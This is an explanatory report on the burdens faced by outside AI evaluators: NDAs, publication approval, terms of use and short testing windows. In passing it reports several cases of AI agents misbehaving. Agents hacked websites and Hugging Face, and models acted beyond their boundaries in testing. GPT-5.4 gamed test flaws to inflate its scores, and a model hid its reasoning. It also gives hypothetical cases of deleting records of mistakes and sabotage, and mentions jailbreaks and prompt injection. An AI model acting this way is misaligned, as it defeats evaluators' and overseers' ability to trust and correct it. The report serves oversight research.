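# How compliance and reporting burdens affect third-party AI auditors

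## What outside AI auditors do and what is demanded of them

Third-party AI auditors are outside organisations that test AI systems or examine the practices of the companies that build or use them, then report what they find. Their work ranges from checking a hiring tool for racial bias to trying to get an unreleased chatbot to help with a biological weapon. Demand for this work grew quickly in 2026. After AI agents under test attacked business and government websites, the heads of leading AI companies promised to let outsiders evaluate their models. California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" (private evaluators that a government licenses or recognises) and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

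Others set most of the conditions under which these evaluators work. Developers have them sign confidentiality agreements and often clear their reports before publication. Legislatures specify what some audits must contain. The compliance burden is the time, money and constraints that these rules and contract terms impose on the evaluator. The reporting burden is the part that comes from documenting, disclosing or submitting information in a required form.

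### Audit, evaluation and assurance

People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, but a reader can conclude different things from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. An audit is a narrower activity in which an independent party examines a system or a company against a stated standard or claim and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. A team that gives a model a set of virology questions and finds that it answers 60% of them correctly has done an evaluation. If the team then checks whether the developer ran the biological tests that its own safety policy promises, and reaches a conclusion, the team is auditing.

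Assurance is the confidence that a reader can reasonably place in an audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the first, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, which they compare to the "reasonable assurance" of financial auditing, the auditor sees more private material and looks at the company as a whole. The fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the third and fourth levels infeasible for now.

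By this standard, much of what people call AI auditing is closer to evaluation. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, write that auditing in their sense does not yet exist for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They do acknowledge early examples at the lowest level, such as the nonprofit METR's review of a risk report from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. One obstacle is that outsiders often have little to audit against, because companies describe their safeguards vaguely and set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. Measurement is another obstacle. The UK government's AI Security Institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, after about a year of work, that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

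*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, excludes auditing from its scope. It describes three other jobs for outsiders: confirming the developer's tests, testing the model by different methods, and providing expertise the developer lacks. Only the first resembles an audit, and the last is closer to consulting.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on audits of how AI components work together. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. In aerospace, by comparison, independent outsiders follow a traceable process under a recognised standard and test whole systems for system-level faults. Davis and colleagues searched in late 2024 and studied one specialised kind of audit, so their count doesn't show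 how many audits companies commission today.

The label "auditor" fits best where a law supplies the standard. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit with prescribed calculations. EU law requires a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets legal requirements, before certain high-risk AI systems go on sale. An outside party that does either job is auditing in the strict sense, even if the standard is poor. "External evaluator" is a wider term for anyone outside the developer who tests a system or examines the developer's practices.

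### The kinds of external evaluator

Among the nonprofits that test frontier models, METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and SecureBio looks for biological risks. Commercial testers include Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's researchers as the "primary audience" for that work. Consulting and accounting firms are also entering the field. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The accounting firm PwC sells assurance services for AI.

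Bias auditors mostly examine narrower systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to check whether the results differ by sex or race. ORCAA, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, is one such auditor. A notified body is an outside assessor that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. TÜV SÜD has long been a notified body for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act extends the arrangement to some AI systems.

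Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release by agreement with developers. They can draw on national-security expertise that private testers lack. Academics, such as the Princeton group that runs the HAL evaluations of AI agents, usually work with the same access as any customer, so they avoid most of the contracts but can't see most of the private evidence. Specialists in frontier safety are scarce across all these groups. Brundage and colleagues estimate that they probably number a few hundred full-time staff.

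The burdens depend on the type of audit. A bias auditor may be free to publish the results but have to use a prescribed formula, while someone testing an unreleased model can often choose the method but faces limits on what they can publish.

### One engagement, from contract to report

When OpenAI asks an outside evaluator to test an unreleased model a few weeks before launch, the evaluator must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such agreements, which define confidential information to include the model's outputs, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offers evaluators payment or free use of its models, never contingent on the results, and some decline the offer.

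Before evaluators receive sensitive material, the Frontier Model Forum wants them to show that they can protect it, which means already having data-handling rules and access controls in place. Individual evaluators can also be vetted. For a set of longer assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026, the company can in many cases approve each member of the outside team and choose which employees the team speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

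A well-organised evaluator does much of its work before it gets access to the model. The AI Security Institute writes, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the report in advance, because time pressure during testing makes quality checks difficult. It calls this practice preregistration, and no developer or regulator required it.

The developer then decides how much access to give. The Frontier Model Forum's principle is to provide only the minimum information necessary. By default, OpenAI provides models meant for public release. If it accepts that a test requires more, it may also provide a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests, or the model's written reasoning. The AI Security Institute regards a helpful-only version as essential to measuring what a model can do, and also wants regular technical talks with the company's staff. Developers and auditors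 can agree that access should match the test but disagree about what access the test requires.

Testing has to fit inside the access window, the period in which the evaluator may use the model. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers by how long they take. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual work take another one to two weeks, and full expert attacks or studies with human participants can take several more. Brundage and colleagues found that windows rarely exceeded a few weeks and often lasted only days. Evaluators with one week can run the automated tests but may not have time to investigate anything alarming they find. Developers may also influence how evaluators test. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks anyone measuring its models' capabilities to run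 at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent.

The draft report then goes back to the developer. OpenAI reviews it for confidentiality and factual accuracy and must agree in writing before the evaluator publishes, a condition known as publication approval. The developer usually also publishes its own report, the "system card", a safety document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards and that it shows evaluators any summary of their work before release.

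Finally, OpenAI recommends that each published report state the claim under test, the exact system, the computing budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks on whether the result is valid. METR published its report on GPT-5, and Apollo Research its report on the earlier o1 model, after OpenAI had reviewed them.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, face a different mix of these demands. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and broad internal access. NDTV reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, to which METR may object publicly. In return, the evaluators work under tighter restrictions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects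 cannot see the team's work. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest access tier, such as SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

### Where the demands come from

Most of the demands in that sequence come from the developer, which controls the model and can refuse access to it. That gives the developer more leverage in negotiating every other term. Evaluators also usually hope to be invited back, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that they admit to watching their words for that reason.

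Regulators, by contrast, demand registration, proof of competence, and a prescribed method or report. Their rules apply equally to every evaluator, unlike developers' contracts. A legal duty to commission audits can give evaluators work that does not depend on a developer's goodwill, but it can also make the audits less ambitious. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

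Evaluators also set requirements for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. In September 2026 the Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, their access and the broader terms of the engagement.

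That last condition conflicts with OpenAI's published contract language, which makes the agreement's terms confidential. An evaluator bound by both needs OpenAI's permission to comply with both.

### Capacity, independence and quality

A demand can affect an evaluator's capacity, independence and audit quality. Capacity is how many evaluations of a given depth an evaluator, or the whole field, can complete in a set time. A month of contract negotiation reduces it. Independence is the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without fear of losing pay or access. Audit quality is the probability that an audit finds and reports a real problem without reporting problems that do not exist.

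Accounting researchers split the first half of that definition into two factors:

quality = P(finding the problem) × P(reporting it, once found)

A confidentiality agreement raises the chance that an evaluator finds a flaw but lowers the chance that the finding is published. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator with only public access would find a certain flaw 30% of the time and would always publish it. Quality, the product of the two chances, is 0.30. If the evaluator signs an agreement and sees the model's private reasoning, it finds the flaw 60% of the time, but the developer must clear the finding for publication. Quality rises to 0.48 if the developer clears 80% of findings and falls to 0.24 if it clears 40%. In this example, the public learns more under the agreement only if the developer clears more than half. The real clearance rate is hard to observe because a suppressed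 finding leaves no public trace.

The sum leaves out two benefits of the agreement. The developer hears about the flaw even if the public never does, and may fix it. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American government institutes found problems that developers addressed before release. Review by the developer's engineers can also catch the evaluator's mistakes, which reduces false alarms. Neither benefit requires the developer to have the power to block publication, so the evaluator can keep the final say.

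### Useful and wasteful burdens

A burden has value if it provides security, comparability or trust that a lighter rule would not. In principle, security rules meet this standard fairly easily. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond their intended boundaries during testing.

Reporting rules can be worth the extra work they create for auditors. When METR tested GPT-5.4, initial results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Skilled human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI cites the case as a reason for reports to describe such checks.

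Some burdens bring little benefit. Brundage and colleagues found that developers almost always negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator. Lawyers therefore have to settle each time what counts as confidential and who may publish what. Some of the variation between contracts reflects real differences between, for example, a biology test and a cybersecurity test, but negotiating the rest uses capacity that standard clauses would save.

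Demands that benefit one party but disadvantage another are harder to judge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Confidential information can still include very different things. Clubic reports that Anthropic distinguishes information that would help malicious actors from commercial secrets, such as details of training and computing power. Hiding information that would help malicious actors protects the public, while hiding commercial secrets protects the company and benefits the public only to the extent that the company would otherwise have refused the evaluator access.

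## Confidentiality agreements, publication approval and terms of use

Outside evaluators must accept limits on what they can say about an unreleased model before they can see it. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, these limits depend heavily on a few definitions. The excerpts, which OpenAI describes as illustrative, variously refer to the evaluator as "Supplier", "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". They therefore probably come from more than one agreement, and a given evaluator may have signed only some of the clauses.

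### What the contracts make confidential

The main confidentiality clause covers the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator receives or gains access to during the work. A score that an evaluator calculates after writing and running its own test is therefore as confidential as an internal document that OpenAI handed over.

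The evaluator must keep all this in strict confidence and may use it only to perform services for OpenAI. Read literally, that would stop a team from using a lesson it learned at OpenAI to improve a test of another company's model, which would be a serious loss in a field with so few specialists. A separate clause on publications softens the rule by letting the evaluator use its work product for noncommercial research, teaching and academic publication. The evaluator still needs advance written permission to reveal confidential information, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before any publication or disclosure.

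For publications, confidential information includes the outputs of any "non-public model" and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using one. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date. The definition also covers individual versions and snapshots (copies of a model saved at different stages of development), so results from an early snapshot that is never released stay confidential even after a later version is released.

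The clause is broader than the check on confidentiality and accuracy that OpenAI describes. It doesn't list the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval, and it sets no deadline for an answer.

The duty of confidence doesn't cover information that was already public, that evaluators already knew, that they lawfully got from someone else, or that they developed independently. Because OpenAI published the excerpts, evaluators can presumably discuss that wording, but not the rest of their contracts.

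Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality also ends two years after the information was disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers studying how models have changed can wait two years, but that is too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model, which the developer may have replaced by then. The exception could also cover much of what readers would most like to know, such as how a training method produced a fault. A small nonprofit would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court would consider something a trade secret.

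### An unfavourable result before release

Suppose that three weeks before OpenAI plans to launch a model, an evaluator finds that the model deletes records of its own mistakes in 8% of trials. The evaluator can tell OpenAI straight away, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to tell anyone else, including journalists, a government institute that is testing the same model, or a rival developer whose models may have the same fault.

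The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires. Even then, the evaluator must try to limit what becomes public and must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A voluntary warning to a regulator doesn't fit that exception, so the evaluator would need permission unless a whistleblower law overrode the contract. None of the excerpts makes an exception for urgent danger to the public.

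How the evaluator's position changes on 22 March depends on what OpenAI did with the warning. If OpenAI launches the model with the fault, the evaluator can repeat the test on the public version, because one of the excerpts exempts noncommercial research on generally available models from the duty of confidence. But the publications clause still requires approval for any use of the evaluator's work product, which might include rerunning a test written for OpenAI, so a cautious evaluator would ask first.

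If OpenAI repaired the fault before launch, the second test would find nothing, and the original result would stay confidential because it concerned an unreleased snapshot. The public would get a safer model but wouldn't learn that the fault existed, whether OpenAI's own tests had missed it, or how thorough the repair was. Results from a helpful-only version would also stay confidential, because customers never receive that version.

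If an evaluator doesn't have approval to publish by launch day, the only public account of its evaluation may be in OpenAI's system card, whose wording OpenAI controls. If the evaluator has published nothing, readers can't tell whether it is satisfied with that summary or still waiting for permission.

OpenAI does allow some criticism to be published. It asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It then chose to record which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which the published clauses would not have required.

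### Redaction instead of approval

A narrower arrangement lets the developer have particular passages removed but not block the report. SecureBio says it does this in every assessment, building on the voluntary AEF-1 standard. It sends its report to the developer before publication, and the developer may identify confidential business information for removal. Developers may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

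SecureBio's assessments of unreleased OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published contract language. Either SecureBio negotiated different terms or it relies on OpenAI to approve each report. SecureBio still needs approval to publish its work with Anthropic. A rule against redacting unfavorable findings does little to protect an evaluator if the developer can refuse to approve the whole report.

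OpenAI's terms for outside researchers varied widely during 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers couldn't judge how much was missing.

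METR and Redwood researchers secured better terms when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers therefore had to trust the investigators, rather than OpenAI, to judge what was important.

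On 9 October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). On 16 November it announced the resulting agreements, under which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, discussions with employees, and "responsible disclosure periods". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to address findings before publication.

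Apollo published its own account of its terms. thezvi quotes Apollo's promise of two public reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI has confidential evidence redacted, Apollo may explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to assess it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. These rights matter because OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo. Mother Jones reports that it may do so on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

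Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo couldn't publish that based on the conversation alone. It would need either a formal statement from OpenAI, which the agreement calls an attestation, or independent proof such as system logs. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep rumours and misunderstandings out of the report. But without independent proof, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, even if the engineer's account was true and damaging.

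Each contract is separate, so one evaluator's rights may not apply to another. For example, METR may publicly object to redactions at Anthropic, but under the July pilot at OpenAI, it could not independently disclose redactions. Anthropic acknowledged in a post quoted by CNBC (2026) that no standards yet existed for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

### Does the developer need a veto?

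Accuracy is the least persuasive reason to give a developer a veto, since its engineers can point out mistakes in a draft without controlling its publication. If the developer and the auditor still disagree, the developer can publish a reply. SecureBio also publishes corrections when it finds errors in its reports or changes its opinion.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, warned in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that outside access can put at risk both trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. According to The Straits Times, AI companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. Publication approval does little to prevent this, because someone passing secrets to a competitor would be unlikely to submit them for review first.

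Redaction is usually enough to protect secrets that appear in a draft. It works less well when the conclusion and the secret are hard to separate. For example, an evaluator might find that a model learned to hide its reasoning because of a particular training method. If the developer redacts the method, readers learn that the model hides its reasoning but not why, and other developers can't check whether they have made the same mistake. If the developer also decides what is confidential and can classify any awkward detail as a trade secret, it has something close to a veto over publication. It is therefore important that evaluators have the right to describe redactions and that there is some way to settle disputes.

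The best reason to withhold information is that it is hazardous, but the developer doesn't have to be the one who decides. SecureBio withholds dangerous biological material after checking it against an existing set of topics that models should refuse to discuss, or after consulting academics, civil society and governments. Flaws that a developer can fix justify a limited delay in publication, to give the developer time to act. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* generally allows at most 60 days between telling a developer about a security vulnerability in a public system and telling the public, unless both sides agree to extend it. The policy makes an exception for binding confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator that signs one can lose the benefit of its own deadline.

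The best argument for a veto may be that developers who have one will show evaluators more. The July pilot fits this, since METR and Redwood saw internal code and documents, spoke to technical staff, and published only a summary. Yet Anthropic gave METR broad internal access without a veto, and OpenAI promised Apollo training data and unreleased models on terms that don't allow redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Well-known evaluators can evidently get deep access without accepting a veto, at least while developers are under heavy public pressure. Less prominent evaluators may not have the leverage to refuse one.

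### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

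Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, but denied sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

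Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The public statements don't describe the information involved or what the researchers did with it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the allegation was about sharing confidential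 information with an outside safety organisation.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because Korbak's and Balesni's accounts rest largely on conversations with no public record, and OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees less willing to help evaluators. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. That is one dismissed employee's account of what others feel. But the fear would be understandable if employees don't know which conversations broke the rules, and they may respond by avoiding all of them.

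Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI included METR in the November agreements. The new terms do control contact with employees more closely. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to others and seek official statements about things they had learned informally.

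Pre-approval at least tells some employees that they may talk. But it discourages employees who know about a problem and are not on the approved list, because they can't discuss it in any depth without their employer finding out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

### Testing without a contract

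Researchers can avoid publication approval by testing a public model as ordinary customers, but they then have to accept the developer's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that leading companies' terms prohibited much independent safety research. The terms barred researchers, for instance, from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (getting them to ignore their safeguards) to assess threats to US national security. Testing a model's safeguards often requires trying to jailbreak it.

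The most immediate penalty is a suspended account. Only account holders can see these models' output, so a suspension can end a study halfway through. According to the brief, companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws, but it gives no frequency. Researchers who depend on a model for other work have a further reason to choose less provocative questions.

Researchers also risk legal action. NTIA listed claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement, and getting around a company's controls. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) may have narrowed how the federal anti-hacking law applies to some research, but NTIA said this and other rulings had not fully dispelled researchers' fears. Even a claim that would fail in court can deter a researcher who can't afford to defend against it.

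Developers have some reason for these restrictions. A request for help with a cyberattack looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, and a company that let anyone cite research as an excuse would have trouble enforcing its safeguards. NTIA also noted that evaluations can expose personal data, such as loan applicants' information, and concluded that researchers should be vetted before they get access to certain parts of an AI system. Vetting makes sense for private model components, but a developer that also requires it for public models is again choosing who can test them.

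In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which the Stanford brief summarises, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish good-faith research. They reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection. The idea comes from software security, where companies' voluntary promises, established norms for reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice already protect people who look for vulnerabilities.

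To be useful, a developer's commitment to protect good-faith research has to cover both lawsuits and suspensions that cut off access to the model, because protection from one doesn't prevent the other. It also has to define good faith in a way that doesn't depend on whether the developer likes the result.

OpenAI has protected some of this research. In an earlier version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, it promised not to take legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of the policy, treated qualifying research as authorised under anti-hacking law, and waived any terms of use that would interfere with that research. In return, even researchers who had never signed a contract had to report vulnerabilities promptly, test only the systems that OpenAI listed, and keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

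That policy was also written for security vulnerabilities, such as a flaw that exposes customers' passwords, so it fits less well with other problems AI evaluators look for, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. OpenAI revised the policy in November 2025, and in March 2026 it started a separate programme that rewards people for reporting AI-specific safety problems, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. The programme covers risks such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of an AI agent. The rewards encourage researchers to report the problems on the company's list, but they don't by themselves protect someone who tests for other problems or publishes without permission.

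Deadlines can also conflict. An evaluator that followed Transluce's 60-day limit could be ready to publish a month before OpenAI's 90-day target, and under the earlier policy, publishing then would have put its legal protection at risk. Transluce uses advance notice as leverage and may give none to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. Those companies could first learn about a flaw when the public does.

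## Short testing periods and limited access

An evaluator that accepts a developer's contract still has to finish its tests in the time the developer allows. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four business days, or six calendar days. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed its testing conditions under that standard, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

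### How much time evaluators get

SecureBio had slightly longer with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, which it could use from 2 to 9 April 2026, a period that included six weekdays. It ran several sets of automated tests, and three of its scientists spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. The model scored higher than every human specialist who had taken SecureBio's virology test. But SecureBio didn't systematically check whether users could jailbreak the model, so it couldn't say whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated person. An evaluator with about a week has to leave out some tests, though SecureBio did not attribute this gap to the short testing period.

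Other evaluators have had similar periods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. He expects the problem to get worse. Evaluators may also have to spend some of that notice period agreeing terms and preparing, which leaves less time with the model.

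These cases come from evaluators and developers that chose to disclose the conditions, so they may not be typical. But they fit Brundage and colleagues' finding that testing periods rarely exceed a few weeks. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

### Paperwork in a short window

Some of an evaluator's work takes about the same time however long the testing period is. The evaluator has to set up accounts, connect the tests to the developer's system, check that they run properly on the new model, and write up the results in the required form. Suppose this takes a team of five testers a combined 60 hours. That is 7.5% of the 800 hours the team has in 20 eight-hour days, but 37.5% of the 160 hours it has in four.

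The team has 740 hours left for testing in the 20-day window and 100 in the four-day one, so a window five times as long leaves more than seven times as much testing time. A late cut from five days to four, as happened with Astra, would remove a fifth of the team's total hours but 29% of its testing hours. If the developer then asked for another 30 hours of documentation, the team would lose 30% of its remaining testing time in the four-day window, compared with 4% in the 20-day one.

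These figures are invented. An evaluator can improve them by preregistering its tests, as the AI Security Institute does, which moves much of the fixed work outside the testing period. But preparation works best for tests the evaluator already has. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can use public benchmarks, existing tools and basic prompting to find obvious problems. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, or re-run tests that failed for technical reasons.

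A short testing period can limit which methods an evaluator uses, even if the contract allows any method. Evaluators with little time are more likely to choose familiar tests, including public ones that the developer may have used to prepare the model.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) offers a partial remedy for rushed testing, which is to publish more details of each evaluation so that a wider group of experts can look for weaknesses in the method. Writing up those details adds to the reporting burden, but much of the writing can wait until the access window closes. However, outside experts may find a mistake only after the developer has released the model.

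### Fewer runs and weaker evidence

Short windows can also reduce the number of times that evaluators run each test. A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so one clean run proves little about rare failures. If a model fails at a rate *p* and the evaluator runs *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the evaluator can't rule out with 95% confidence:

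(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under a statistical approximation called the rule of three, an evaluator that sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it sees no failures in 60 runs, it can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 5%. For an agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day, these upper bounds correspond to about 10 and 50 failures a day.

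The same formula gives the chance of missing a real problem. If a model sabotages its work in 1% of runs, an evaluator has about a 95% chance of seeing sabotage at least once in 300 runs but only a 45% chance in 60. The shorter test would therefore cut audit quality by more than half, even if the developer approved the whole report for publication.

Computers can complete hundreds of runs overnight if the developer allows enough traffic, but people still have to check the results, as METR's reviewers did with GPT-5.4. If reading one run's record takes 20 minutes, reading 300 takes 100 hours, which is all the testing time the team of five had left in its four-day window. Rushed testing can also hurt the developer, because evaluators who can't repeat a surprising result are more likely to report a danger that isn't there.

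More runs help only if they are independent and resemble the way people will use the model. Evaluators learn little about how a model would behave in a hospital from three hundred attempts at one coding task. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings in which evaluators test a model.

### What evaluators can see

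Evaluators also need access to a version of the model that will answer their test questions. For the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI switched off the separate filters that block dangerous biological requests, but the model itself still refused many of them. On most tasks in a protein-design test, it refused so often that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few remaining answers.

For its next flagship model, OpenAI again disabled the filters and also gave SecureBio a helpful-only version, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. One task was to design genetic sequences that could get past the screening systems of companies that sell DNA. The version with safeguards refused. The helpful-only version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested and reliably found a known way around one commercial screening program, although the method would be inconvenient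 in practice. SecureBio would not have discovered this capability if it had tested only the version with safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the three into access levels, which they propose as a common vocabulary for developers, evaluators and policymakers. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

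| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read its answers and reasoning; use helpful-only versions; switch filters on and off | Operating instructions, hazardous topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
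| AL2 | Train it further on the evaluator's own data; change how it selects words; see the probability it gives each word | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests; further settings and tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
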